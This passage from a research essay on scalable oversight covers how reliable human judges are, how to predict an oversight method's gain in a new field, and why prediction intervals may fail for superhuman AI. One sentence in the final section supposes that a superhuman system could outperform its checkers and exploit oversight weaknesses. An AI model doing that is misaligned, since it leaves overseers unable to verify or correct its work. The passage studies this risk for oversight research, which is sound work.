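Research on lie detection is less encouraging. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, summarise a review by Bond and DePaulo that covered 12,704 people who judged whether others were lying. The judges barely differed in accuracy, but differed much more in how readily they believed people. The reliability of their accuracy scores was about 0.13, where researchers usually want at least 0.70. Law and colleagues ran two further studies, one with English speakers judging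 people who spoke German and one with native German speakers, and again found no real differences in ability.

The result may depend on the material. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) tested students twice, a week apart. Their accuracy was very stable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but not when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. Debate judges also have more evidence than people who rely on a speaker's manner, because they can check claims against each other and against known facts. Still, researchers should check that some judges are consistently better within one field before asking whether their advantage carries over to another.

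Unreliable tests can hide a skill that does carry over. The highest correlation that two tests can be expected to show is:

√(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If judges' scores have a reliability of 0.13 in each of two fields, the correlation between fields will be about 0.13 even if the same ability determines performance in both. With reliabilities of 0.70, it could reach 0.70. Researchers should therefore have each judge assess two separate sets of debates in every field. Agreement between the two sets gives the reliability for that field, and comparing the correlation between fields with these reliabilities shows how much of the skill transfers.

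A judge's biases may be easier to predict in a new field than their skill, which would help researchers plan for errors but not find superjudges. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) studied ten people who rated AI responses for helpfulness in one task and harmlessness in another. Those who often answered "neutral" in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73, though with ten people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9). The stable differences in how readily people believe others also suggest that biases carry over.

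### Predicting the result in a new field

Recchia and colleagues note that the benefits of human-AI teams can depend heavily on the task, so recruiting good judges doesn't guarantee that a method will work in a new field. Researchers can measure how well results carry over by predicting each field's result from the other fields and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

If a method changes accuracy by 12, 8, 15, −2 and 9 percentage points in five fields, the simplest prediction for each field is the average change in the other four.

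| Held-out field | Actual gain | Average of the other four | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 15 | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| D | −2 | 11 | 13 |
| E | 9 | 8.25 | 0.75 |

The predictions are off by 5.4 points on average. The largest error is for field D, where the results from the other fields predict a large benefit but the method did harm.

The average gain across all five fields is 8.4 points, and the standard deviation *s* is 6.4. Researchers can calculate two different 95% intervals from these figures:

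Average gain across fields of this kind: 8.4 ± 2.78 × *s*/√5, or about 0 to 16 points

Gain in one new field: 8.4 ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5), or about −11 to 28 points

The 2.78 is the standard multiplier for five results. The first interval suggests that the method probably helps on average. The second is much wider because it also includes the differences between fields, and it is the relevant one for anyone using the method in a new field. The same calculation gives about a 15% chance that a new field would show a loss.

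Testing more fields only partly helps researchers predict the result in a new one. With 20 fields and the same average and spread, the interval for the average would narrow to about 5 to 11 points, but the interval for a new field would still run from about −5 to 22. To narrow it much further, researchers need to explain why the results differ. If they suspected that the method fails when judges can't follow the reasoning, they could classify new fields by whether judges can follow it and record their predictions before running the experiments.

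Some of the spread may come from chance. With 350 judgements in each of the two groups compared, a field's measured gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so measured gains would differ even if the fields were identical. Fields also differ in headroom, so the same gain can be a much bigger success in one field than another. Clymer and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing a model's accuracy in a new field by the accuracy it could reach after training there. Oversight researchers could likewise report gains as a share of headroom.

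*SkillEval* (2026) estimated the skills of 3,811 language models from three benchmarks, then used these skill profiles to choose a model for each question in two other benchmarks. On MuSR, which needs multi-step reasoning like one of the original three, the chosen model was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% when the training data included MuSR. *SkillEval* counts this as successful transfer, but always choosing the strongest model gave 46.7%, so the profiles added almost nothing. Transfer failed on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 14 of the 62 skills it involved were missing from the training data.

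Prediction can also work in only one direction. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges compared records of models' work in one field to predict the models' ability in another. Records of agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal, predicted ability in maths and science about as well as records from those subjects did. Records from maths and science did not predict agentic ability significantly better than a simple baseline. Neither study measured the benefit of oversight, but their results suggest holding out the field that is least like the others and closest to the target setting. If researchers hold out only fields that resemble the rest, they will overestimate how well their predictions carry over to the target setting.

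### When the target is not another field of the same kind

The interval from −11 to 28 assumes that the new field and the other five were drawn at random from the same population, and that gains across that population roughly follow a normal curve. Superhuman AI probably doesn't belong to that population. Nearly every field in a sandwiching experiment has specialists who can check the answers and a model that is no better than they are. A superhuman system would outperform the specialists, who couldn't check its answers, and it might exploit weaknesses that no earlier model could find. The true result could then fall outside the interval far more than 5% of the time.

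The same five results can even predict harm. Suppose the skill gap between evaluator and model grows in equal steps from field to field, and the gains in that order are 15, 12, 9, 8 and −2. The average is still 8.4, but a straight line fitted to the results falls by 3.8 points per step and predicts a loss of 3 points at the next one. Five results are too few to establish such a trend, and it might not continue in a straight line. But if the size of the gap affects the gain, and the target's gap is larger than any in the experiment, the average is the wrong prediction.

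One proposal for making the experiment more like the real problem of aligning superhuman AI is to use a well-understood field and staff the experiment with people who know as little about that field as researchers know about the real problem.
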